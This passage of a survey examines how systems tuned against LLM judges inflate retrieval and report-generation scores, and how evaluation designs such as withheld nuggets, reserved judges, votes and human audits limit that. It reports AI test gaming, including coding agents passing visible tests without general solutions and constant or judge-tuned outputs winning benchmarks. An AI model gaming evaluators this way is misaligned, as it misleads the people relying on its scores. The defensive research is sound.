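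Different judges may share weaknesses, since GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions when grading rubrics. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote among several judges and excluding any related to the system being scored. They add that models from different families may still share a bias if they were trained on overlapping text.

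An evaluator can also keep the same judge but change the source of the nuggets, as *DoGMaTiQ* did with nuggets from Claude and Llama. This can expose circularity between a system and one nugget list, but not a weakness in how Auto-ARGUE matches nuggets to sentences, because Auto-ARGUE did the matching for both sets.

Developers who train a model can also use a signal that needs no second judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the model learns what the rubric asks for. This signal tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 within each run, and peaked within 100 training steps of it. A developer could use it to decide roughly when to stop training. It doesn't measure how much of the gain so far is inflation,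 and a model that has learned to follow a bad rubric would presumably do well on it.

### Leaking half the nuggets

When a system has the gold nuggets, blind assessors who grade with the same list may miss the inflation. A withheld-nugget test checks whether the system also got better at covering facts it hadn't been told about.

The evaluator splits the gold list at random, gives one half to the system, and scores both halves:

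| Nuggets | Covered without the leak | Covered with the leak |
|---|---|---|
| 6 leaked | 3 | 6 |
| 6 withheld | 3 | 3 |
| All 12 | 6 | 9 |

Recall on the full list rises from 0.50 to 0.75. All of the increase comes from the leaked half, so it does not show that the system has become better at working out what belongs in a report. Some of the improvement would have carried over if coverage of the withheld half had risen to 4, while a fall to 2 would have meant that the leaked facts had pushed out others the assessor also wanted.

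The same judge scores both halves, so its general leniency should affect them about equally, which lets the test run without new human grading. But a trick that works on any nugget, such as hinting at a claim without stating it, would raise the scores on both halves and look like real progress. The test can therefore supplement blind assessment but not replace it.

Crucible's experiments leaked the whole gold list, so no part of it was held out. The closest published experiments with held-out criteria come from programming, where a system can see some of the tests its code must pass but not others. *SpecBench* (2026) found that coding agents built on both strong and weak models passed nearly all the visible tests. They did worse on the hidden tests, and the gap between the two was smaller for stronger models but remained even for the strongest.

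A gap of this kind can come from lack of ability as well as from gaming. *Countdown-Code* (2026) therefore doesn't count a solution as cheating just because it passes the visible tests and fails the hidden ones. A monitor must find evidence such as values copied straight from the visible tests. The nugget version avoids part of this problem by also scoring the system without the leak. Even an honest system misses some withheld nuggets, so the relevant comparison is between a system's coverage of them with and without the leak.

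Hidden tests can also miss gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025) reports three cases in which Claude Code, running Sonnet 4, used a shortcut that passed both the visible and the hidden tests of a problem without solving it in general. The test cases were too poorly distributed to expose the shortcut. Nuggets could have the same weakness if an assessor drew all 12 from the same two or three news stories. A system given six of the nuggets could find those stories and get the other six from them.

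Near-duplicates cause a similar leak. If two of the 12 nuggets are almost the same, a random split into halves separates them 55% of the time, and the system then effectively knows a withheld nugget. Yang and colleagues had this problem when they randomly dropped criteria from a training rubric, because a near-copy of a dropped criterion could still reward the same behaviour. They grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit. In a replay of logged verdicts, this reduced the average correlation between a dropped criterion and its closest remaining criterion from 0.41 to 0.07. That figure is a best case, because they formed the replay's groups from the verdicts, whereas in training they grouped criteria by similarity of wording. For a short nugget list, a person could find the duplicates by reading it and keep them in the same half.

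### Uncertainty in the estimate

Most of the experiments use few requests: 19 for Crucible on NeuCLIR, 16 assessed ones for RAGTIME, and 27 human-judged queries for UMBRELA. Inflation is the difference between two gains, and each gain is the difference between two scores, so noise in all four scores affects it.

Pairing removes some of the noise. The evaluator calculates inflation for each request, using both versions and both graders, and then averages the results. Suppose the average over 16 requests is 0.17 and the standard deviation between requests is 0.25. The standard error is 0.25/√16, or about 0.06, and a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.30. There is probably some inflation, but it could be slight or severe. Halving the interval's width would take about four times as many requests.

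Resampling is a more convenient way to get an interval for the inflated share, because the share is a ratio. A computer draws 16 requests at random from the original 16, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the share. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the results is the interval. The four scores for a request have to stay together in each draw. Drawing single nuggets instead of whole requests would make the interval too narrow, because nuggets from the same request tend to succeed or fail together.

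The paired t-tests in *Insider Knowledge* check whether Auto-ARGUE's score rose, not how much of the rise is inflation. A significant gain under the judge and an insignificant one under the assessors doesn't establish inflation either. For example, the judge's gain might be 0.10 (interval 0.06 to 0.14) and the assessors' 0.07 (interval −0.01 to 0.15). Only the first is significant, but the two gains differ by just 0.03.

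*DoGMaTiQ* cites an estimate that about 10 requests are enough for good rank correlations, and its own results are consistent with that. The estimate is less reassuring for measuring inflation, because ranking 59 runs is easier than measuring a change in one of them.

The judge may also change. When *DoGMaTiQ* repeated an earlier check of Auto-ARGUE on the same NeuCLIR runs, it got a tau of 0.63 instead of 0.73. It attributes the drop to randomness in the language model and to stricter revisions of Auto-ARGUE. Comparing a new version of a system with an old score can therefore make a stricter judge look like a worse system, so evaluators should score both versions with the same release of the judge, preferably several times.

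Human assessors disagree too, and with small counts this can change the conclusion. If one assessor finds 7 nuggets in the second report and another finds 8, the inflated share is two thirds by the first count and one third by the second. If each assessor grades both versions in random order, much of the difference between strict and lenient assessors cancels out. At least two assessors should grade the same reports, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the assessor.

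Even a precise estimate covers only the qualities that were measured. If a system's answers gain two nuggets but become incoherent, a human count of nuggets will still rise. Mahmoud and colleagues' panel reversed its preference once it no longer had the rubric, so it seems wise to have some assessors compare the two versions without any list and choose the one they would rather read.

### Faults that judges of research agents miss

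How far we can trust a second judge depends partly on how many faults judges overlook. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges notice faults in the work of research agents, which search in many steps and then write a long report with sources. An LLM editor inserted one fault into either the record of an agent's work or its final report, and left the rest unchanged. Two trained annotators confirmed that only the edited version had the fault. A judge passed if it gave the original a strictly higher score.

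The faults were in the agent's reasoning (140 pairs), its use of tools (132) or its report (200). These are the percentages that some of the judges caught:

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7 | 27.3 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4 | 54.5 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 50.8 | 38.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3 | 53.0 | 35.0 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.0 | 2.3 | 9.5 |

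The highest figure in each column is also the best among all 14 judges. A tie counts as a failure, so a result below 50% doesn't mean the judge preferred the faulty version; perhaps it more often rated the two versions equal. If a change to a system introduces faults like these, a judge's score may stay the same while the human score falls, and a second judge may also miss the faults.

GPT-5.4's detection rate rose from 38.0% to 55.3% when it graded only the affected part of a report, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 32.5% to 56.9%. This favours methods that grade sentence by sentence, as Auto-ARGUE does. But some faults, such as drifting off topic, were easier to detect in the whole report, and a judge that sees only single sentences would tend to miss them.

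These results probably overstate the problem in one respect, because the edits were deliberately small and a report with one weak passage may deserve almost the same score as before. They probably also understate it, because the judges that graded pieces were given the piece with the fault, whereas a real evaluator has to check every piece and will raise some false alarms. The annotators knew which fault to look for, so their agreement doesn't show how often an ordinary assessor would have caught it. Newer judges may also do better.

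### The cases side by side

| Case | Access | Result under the judge | Human evidence | Missing for a full estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search runs sorted by UMBRELA's grades | The judge's labels | Twelve runs above 0.95 | Scores rose, but the same twelve reached only 0.68–0.72 | Both scores before sorting |
| Waterloo's uwc2 | A similar public prompt | From 7th to 3rd | From 9th to 4th | Scores instead of ranks |
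| Crucible with the citation filter (RAGTIME) | The judge's prompt | Support up 0.119 | Support up 0.054 | Error bars and complete human labels |
| Crucible with gold nuggets and filters | Nuggets and prompts | 0.97–0.99 on four measures | Its builders were divided over two reports | Blind grades and withheld nuggets |
| GPT-4 Turbo told to write more | The judge's taste for length | Win rate up 14.3 points | None for these answers | Blind grades |
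| Constant reply (AlpacaEval) | The template and repeated queries | 86.5% win rate | Unnecessary, as the reply is worthless | Nothing |
| Medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini | Verdicts used as rewards | Score kept rising | None, but an LLM panel's score levelled off | Blind grades |
| Self-rewriting compliance prompt | The judge's verdicts | From 23.1% to 80.0% | Precision did not improve, by one practitioner's account | Blind grades and repeated runs |

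The inflated share can be calculated exactly only for the constant reply, where it is 100%. For the citation filter, a rough estimate is a little over half. For the others, at least one of the four scores in the formula is missing or comes from a language model.

In all of these cases, something close to the judge's own verdict, or a known preference of the judge, shaped the output, but the systems had different amounts of freedom. With UMBRELA's grades and the citation filter, the system could only select from existing passages or sentences, and human scores rose. The constant reply and the compliance prompt allowed any wording that worked on the judge, and the answers did not improve.

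Crucible with the gold nuggets drew its sentences from real documents but had the evaluator's list of what to look for, so it fits neither group.

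## Evaluation designs that limit inflation

In a blind evaluation, developers cannot see the judge criteria while they build their systems. Few evaluations are fully blind. Most designs withhold one part of the criteria or make it less useful to know, and each has a cost:

| Design | Access it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden nuggets, released late | The gold list | Outsiders can't score new systems until the release |
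| Fresh requests each year | Old nuggets and labels that a system or its model has learned | New human grading every year |
| Secret prompt | The judge's exact instructions | Outsiders can't check or repeat the scores |
| Reserved judge model | The judge's own verdicts | No system may use a capable model |
| Several judges | Knowledge of the deciding vote | More model calls |
| Nuggets written by people | A list that a similar model would also write | Hours of expert time |
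| Several measures and a human audit | None, but inflation becomes easier to see | Hours of expert time |

### Hidden nuggets and fresh requests

Organisers can hide the nuggets simply by releasing the requests and documents, collecting the runs, and publishing the gold list after the deadline. Crucible scored near-perfectly when it had the gold list and the judge's prompts, which gives a rough idea of how much inflation hiding the list could prevent.

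The protection weakens once the list is public, because developers can train on it, as they did with Crucible's classifier. It also weakens if a model can guess the nuggets from the request.

Delaying the release leaves researchers without a way to score new systems in the meantime. An online service could score them, but every score reveals a little about the list. If the service reports recall for each request, a developer can add one sentence to a report and resubmit it. A rise in recall of 1/12 means the sentence matched one of the 12 gold nuggets. Because each submission can test one fact for every request, 40 submissions would test 40 facts per request. The service can make this much harder by limiting submissions and reporting only the average over all requests, rounded to two decimals. With 19 requests, one nugget changes that average by only 1/(12 × 19), or about 0.004.

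Testing on new topics helps when nuggets and labels are already public. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz and colleagues recommend collecting new human judgments regularly, and suggest that a drop in a system's score on new topics is a sign of memorisation. But the new topics may be harder, so the drop needs to be compared with that of an older system that can't have seen the old labels. If the first system falls from 0.60 to 0.50 and the older one from 0.50 to 0.47, only 0.07 of the first drop suggests memorisation.

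New judgments are expensive. Farzi and colleagues put the cost of a large campaign such as TREC in the tens of thousands of dollars, and assessors can usually cover only some of the requests. In their data for the 2025 tracks, assessors had judged 16 of RAGTIME's 122 requests and 22 of the RAG track's 105.

New requests also don't fix the judge's weaknesses. RAGTIME's requests were new in 2025, yet Crucible's citation filter still raised Auto-ARGUE's support score about twice as much as the human assessors' score. The constant reply for chat benchmarks was tuned without using the benchmarks' questions.

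### Secret prompts and reserved judges

Dietz and colleagues want evaluation campaigns to hide the judge's identity and prompt. Hiding them would have stopped Crucible from calling Auto-ARGUE's functions. It would also have made the constant reply much harder to build, because its designers needed the judge's template.

But a secret prompt wouldn't have stopped Waterloo's uwc1, whose developers used a different, public prompt. Secrecy therefore seems more useful against tricks that depend on the judge's exact wording than against systems that contain a similar judge. It also helps less if developers can query the judge repeatedly, as the self-rewriting compliance system did.

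Organisers can instead reserve a model for judging and ask developers not to use it. Dietz and colleagues describe a similar practice at Valence, a company that offers AI coaching at work. Valence uses separate models to write and score its coaching dialogues, because models favoured their own text and made the coaching look more effective than people judged it to be. It also calibrates the scoring model against human labels. Dietz and colleagues don't report how much inflation these steps removed.

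The scores that Balog and colleagues published allow a small test. Two of their rankers compare passages in pairs with the same method, but one runs on Gemini 1.5 Flash and the other on FLAN-UL2. Subtracting the second ranker's NDCG from the first's gives the Gemini ranker's lead:

| Source of labels | Lead on 2019 queries | Lead on 2020 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Human assessors | 0.013 | −0.019 |
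| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.047 | 0.028 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.019 | 0.016 |
| Gemini Pro, version 1 | 0.014 | 0.020 |

On the 2019 queries, Gemini 1.5 Flash overstated its own ranker's lead by 0.034. The other two judges overstated it by 0.006 and 0.001, so switching to a different Gemini model removed most of the inflation. Switching removed much less on the 2020 queries, where Flash overstated the lead by 0.047 and the others by 0.035 and 0.039. These results cover only one pair of rankers and fewer than 60 queries a year, but they suggest that organisers should reserve a whole model family.

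*DoGMaTiQ*'s switch from Llama's nuggets to Claude's points the same way, though some of the improvement may have come from better nuggets.

Reserving a model for judging is hard to enforce unless organisers can inspect each system's code. Commercial providers may also change or retire the reserved model, as Dietz and colleagues warn. Organisers can keep a copy of an open model forever, but developers can download it too.

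A judge that can't write reports may be easier to reserve for evaluation. *UNH @ Rag4Reports* (Tran, McCarthy and colleagues) describes judges that students entered in a challenge based on RAGTIME data. Their best judge used DeBERTa, a small classifier, to check whether the first document cited for a passage supported it. Its ranking of systems had a tau of 0.559 with the human ranking, the highest of any submitted judge, compared with 0.636 for the organisers' Auto-ARGUE. DeBERTa isn't suited to writing reports, so the judge would be unlikely to favour text from its own model. A developer could still use it to filter sentences, as Crucible did with Auto-ARGUE.

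### Votes among several judges

A system gains less from satisfying one judge when a majority vote decides. If three judges each accept 20% of unsupported sentences, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will accept 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³, or 10.4%, of those sentences.

Now suppose a developer filters the report with one of these judges, so that judge accepts every unsupported sentence that remains. The vote accepts such a sentence if at least one of the other two judges makes a mistake, which happens 1 − 0.8², or 36%, of the time. The vote therefore helps a good deal even when the developer knows one of the judges, since that judge alone would accept all of these sentences.

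However, if all three judges make the same mistakes, the vote also accepts every remaining unsupported sentence. Judges from the same model family have more mistakes in common. On the 2020 queries, all three Gemini judges in the table put the Gemini ranker ahead, while the human assessors put it behind, so a vote among the three Gemini judges would not have changed the result.

Balog and colleagues recommend using several models as judges and reporting how the scores vary between them. If the scores vary widely, readers would at least know that the result depends on the judge. Dietz and colleagues also suggest rotating the judges, so that developers don't know which one they will face.

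Their rule for leaving out judges related to the system being scored is harder to apply, because it gives different systems different panels, and one panel may be more lenient than another. To prevent this, Balog and colleagues ask for the same judges, prompts and settings for every system in a comparison. An evaluator can satisfy both requirements by leaving out any judge related to any of the systems compared. That works for two systems, but a leaderboard with systems built on every major model might have no judges left.

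### People who choose the nuggets first

Nuggets written by people should be harder for a model to guess, but the advantage shrinks if people start from a model's draft. Dietz and colleagues call this the rubber-stamp effect, which fatigue makes worse, and cite experiments in which people went along with a model even when it was clearly wrong.

One proposal, taken from security work, is to use vigilance tests to detect careless checking. The organisers plant errors among the labels that assessors check, and reward assessors for finding errors. An assessor who misses the planted errors has probably stopped checking carefully.

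Organisers can distinguish careful assessors from careless ones by planting a few errors in the draft nugget list. Suppose they add five bad nuggets to a draft of 30. The chance of finding at most one of the five is less than 1% for a careful assessor who catches each with probability 0.8, and 92% for a careless assessor who catches each with probability 0.1. The planted errors have to be about as subtle as the model's real ones, because even a careless assessor would catch obvious errors and pass.

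This kind of test covers errors in the draft but not omissions. An editor might delete all five planted nuggets and still not notice that an important fact is missing. To test for omissions, the organisers could remove a nugget that several experts had called vital and see whether the editor puts it back.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Dietz tries to prevent the problem by having an expert work before the model does. The expert reads answers from anonymous systems in random order, then highlights or writes down what matters. For a request about avocados, the expert highlights a sentence about criminal groups in Mexico's avocado industry and notes that crime rose with the fruit's popularity. A model then turns the highlight and the note into a question, which the expert can edit.

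The expert labels each nugget as something an answer must have, should have or should avoid. Nuggets to avoid could discourage some of the errors and padding that a medical model produced when it was trained on rubrics that mostly listed required facts. Before saving a nugget, the expert can see which answers the judge would match to it and reword it if the matches are too broad or too narrow.

This workflow is more convincing than asking people to correct a model's list. The expert doesn't see a model's suggested nuggets but does read answers that models wrote, so they may still overlook a fact that every system left out. NeuCLIR's assessors avoided this by reading the source documents, which takes longer.

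In the last step, the expert looks at the resulting ranking and can change the category weights if the ranking seems wrong. This can reveal a badly worded nugget, but an expert who keeps adjusting the weights until the ranking matches a first impression learns little from this step. Dietz describes a prototype and doesn't measure whether it reduces anchoring or inflation.

To save experts' time, some evaluators send them only the cases where the judge has low confidence. Dietz warns that this fails if the confidence values are unreliable, because nobody then checks the judge's high-confidence errors. This matters especially for inflation, since a system tuned to a judge will tend to produce errors that the judge accepts confidently.

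Even a perfect list doesn't prevent inflation if the judge matches nuggets too generously. People wrote RAGTIME's nuggets, but Auto-ARGUE still gave Crucible's unfiltered run more than twice the coverage that the assessors did.

### More measures and a human audit

Scoring systems on a second measure may reveal that they were tuned to the first. In development tests on RAGTIME data, Tran and colleagues found that a judge using a five-item checklist ranked systems much as the reference ranking for nugget coverage did (tau 0.669), but its ranking had almost no correlation with the reference ranking for citation support (−0.048). The DeBERTa judge matched the citation ranking better (0.527) than the coverage ranking (0.245). Both reference rankings came largely from Auto-ARGUE, with few human judgments, so these figures mainly show that the two measures capture different things.

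It seems better to report such measures separately than to merge them. Tran and colleagues also entered a judge that averaged a citation score with a score for the retrieved documents. Its tau with the challenge's human ranking was 0.430, lower than the DeBERTa judge's 0.559 and the 0.469 of the judge for retrieved documents. An average can also hide a loss in one measure. If a filter raises citation support by 0.10 and lowers recall by 0.10, the average stays the same.

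Extra measures don't help if the same trick raises all of them, as happened when Crucible had both the gold nuggets and the judge's prompts. An audit, in which people grade a sample of the answers, helps in that case. Balog and colleagues recommend one for any result that depends on an LLM judge.

An evaluator can also use the sample to correct the judge's scores. Suppose the judge gives a system's 100 reports an average of 0.95. On a random 20 of them, the judge's average is 0.94 and the assessors' is 0.60. Subtracting the 0.34 difference from 0.95 gives a corrected estimate of 0.61.

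Each system needs its own audit sample, because inflation differs between systems. If an evaluator had audited only Crucible's unfiltered RAGTIME run and applied the same correction to the run with the citation filter, the correction would not have removed any of the inflation the filter added.

Evaluators can also do the audit later, with real users. Canva, a design company, tests changes to its search engine on requests and documents generated by a language model, which lets it reject bad changes quickly. Changes that pass then go through live experiments with users, according to Dietz and colleagues. A change that only improves scores on the synthetic test should fail in the live experiments, but most academic benchmarks have no users for such experiments.

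### Which designs have been tested

The most direct test would be to run the same subversion probe with and without a design and compare the inflation. Much of the human grading for one such test already exists. Crucible's citation filter produced an inflation of 0.065 on RAGTIME when the judge was the public Auto-ARGUE. Someone could score the same two runs using a private prompt and a model from another family, then subtract the human gain of 0.054 from the new judge's gain. If the new judge's gain were 0.07, the inflation would be 0.016, about three quarters lower than with Auto-ARGUE.

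Most of the evidence so far is less direct. The leads in the Gemini table compare judges with human labels, so they give a very small-scale estimate of how much inflation a different judge model removes. The experiments with Crucible show how many points the gold list and prompts add under Auto-ARGUE, but not how much of that is inflation. The length correction for AlpacaEval sharply reduced GPT-4 Turbo's gain from verbose answers, but those answers had no human grades.

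*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* proposes secret prompts, rotating judges, votes that leave out related models, vigilance tests and a hidden set of topics, but supports them by argument alone. The arguments are mostly good, but an organiser can't tell from them which design is worth paying for.

### How TREC Auto-Judge tests judges blind

The TREC Auto-Judge track ranks LLM judges by how well they agree with people. It takes its requests, runs and human grades from other TREC tracks, called host tracks. *TREC Auto-Judge*, the track proposal by Dietz, Farzi and colleagues, uses RAGTIME as an example. The organisers collect the generated reports, anonymise them and send them to the teams that build judges. Each judge grades every report, for instance from 0 to 10. When the official human judgments arrive, the organisers compare them with the judges' grades.

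Farzi and colleagues built the pilot from runs submitted to RAGTIME, the RAG track and DRAGUN in 2025. They replace team and run names so that judges can't use them, which is sensible because some names hint at how a system works.

Teams can submit files of grades, or submit the judge itself as code through TIRA, a platform for running other people's research software. A team packages its judge in a container with everything it needs to run. The organisers can then run it on data its builders have never seen, and rerun it later with new requests, altered reports or a newer language model.

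The organisers keep the human results secret until the evaluation cycle is over. In a live cycle, judges grade the reports before the human labels exist, so neither the teams nor the companies behind the models can have trained on those labels. Farzi and colleagues add that leaks can still happen. For example, some topics might come from search logs that a model has already learned from.

The track compares LLM judges with human assessors in three ways. It compares their leaderboards using rank correlations, including versions that give more weight to the top systems. It compares their grades for individual reports using agreement measures such as Krippendorff's alpha, which, like Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. It also measures how often they prefer the same report in a pair.

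Farzi and colleagues tried some simple judges on the pilot data. One used no language model and combined word overlap with the request and a preference for responses of 50 to 500 words. The others used a prompt that grades relevance, or for DRAGUN, one that grades how well a report helps readers assess a news article. These are their values of tau:

| Judge | DRAGUN | RAG | RAGTIME, nugget coverage |
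|---|---|---|---|
| No language model | 0.531 | 0.264 | 0.382 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.395 | 0.486 | 0.691 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.432 | 0.507 | 0.673 |

On DRAGUN, the judge without a language model ordered the most run pairs correctly, about 77% against 70% for Llama and 72% for Qwen. Farzi and colleagues attribute this to the track's different task. But the same judge came last on a version of tau that emphasises the top ranks, with 0.268 against 0.336 and 0.362. It seems to have been better at recognising weak runs than at ordering strong ones.

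Farzi and colleagues point out that the reference scores in the RAGTIME column came from Auto-ARGUE running on Llama 3.3, rather than from people. Llama 3.1 beat Qwen on that track but lost to it on the other two, as we would expect if related models agree with each other. The high values in the column mostly measure agreement between LLM judges, so the benchmark, which was designed to study circularity, is itself partly circular.

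The software lets organisers change the documents a judge reads, for example by adding a passage meant to mislead it. Dietz and colleagues scheduled adversarial and "vigilante" tests for the track's second year. In the third year, judges would work alongside human assessors, and in the fourth, the judges would predict when old human judgments are safe to reuse.

The same software could measure score inflation directly. Organisers could take the submitted runs, apply a citation filter or a similar probe, and have every judge score both versions. Human grades for the changed reports would be the main expense.

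TREC Auto-Judge has no results yet for its 2026 cycle. It released its test data, with runs from two host tracks, on August 26 and moved the deadline for judges from September 30 to October 14. Human assessments will come after the TREC conference in November.

One part of the plan could create the problem the track is meant to study. The judge with the best average result becomes the "BEST Auto-Judge", and Dietz and colleagues want researchers to use it until the next cycle whenever human assessment isn't possible. Developers would then spend a year optimising against a single public judge that was selected using systems built before anyone could target it. Choosing a new winner each year would limit the damage, as changing a rubric during training can, but only if the new winner has different weaknesses.

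### Secrecy against reproducibility

Hiding the judge makes it harder to exploit but also harder for others to check. Balog and colleagues ask researchers to report the exact model version, prompts and settings. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) goes further and lists 45 questions that anyone using an LLM judge should answer, grouped into five cards. The questions cover the purpose of the evaluation, the criteria, the tuning of the judge, the final setup and the evidence that it works.

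Some of these questions would expose problems that a score alone would not show. Researchers have to say which models and prompts they tried before choosing one, whether they changed the criteria after seeing results, and whether the judge's code is public. If they used a commercial model, they also have to say when they accessed it and whether they offer an open alternative.

Such details can change how systems rank. Farzi and colleagues ran Auto-ARGUE's citation-checking prompt on Llama 3.1 instead of Llama 3.3 and combined the verdicts differently. Their ranking of RAGTIME runs had a tau of only 0.465 with Auto-ARGUE's own, so the two rankings disagreed on the order of about 27% of pairs. Some of those runs probably had nearly equal scores, but a researcher who knew only the prompt and the model family could not have reproduced the official ranking.

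The two sides agree more than their recommendations suggest, and differ largely over when to publish details of the judge and to whom. Balog and colleagues accept that knowing about the judge makes what they call "eval hacking" possible. Dietz and colleagues don't want developers to know about the judge, but they also propose a yearly competition whose best evaluator would ideally be open source.

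Documentation could also state what the developers of the tested systems could see or run while building them. None of the 45 questions directly covers this. The information would help readers judge how far to trust a score, and it would reveal nothing about the prompt.

One compromise is to publish the prompt and nuggets after the evaluation closes, so that systems in that round can't exploit them but other researchers can still check the results. The organisers could also publish a checksum of the prompt beforehand, a short code that stops matching if anyone alters the text, to show that they didn't change the prompt after seeing the runs.

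The compromise is weaker in the following year, when developers can study the old prompt. Rewording the prompt may not be enough, as uwc1 shows. A new judge model would protect better but make scores from different years hard to compare. Organisers could address this by rescoring some of the old runs with the new judge.

Dietz and colleagues also suggest that a trusted body keep a hidden set of topics. Suppose a benchmark has 80 public requests and 20 hidden ones of similar difficulty. If most systems score about the same on both sets but one scores 0.90 on the public requests and 0.60 on the hidden ones, that system has probably learned the public nuggets. Developers would have to submit their systems as code, which TIRA makes possible, so that the hidden requests never leave the trusted body.

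That body should not enter its own systems, which is hard to arrange in a small field where the same people often build both systems and evaluations, as they did with Crucible.

Like withheld nuggets, a hidden set can't detect a trick that works on any request. Crucible's citation filter, for example, would raise Auto-ARGUE's scores on both sets of requests by about the same amount. The trusted body would need a private judge or human assessors, as well as private requests, to catch that.
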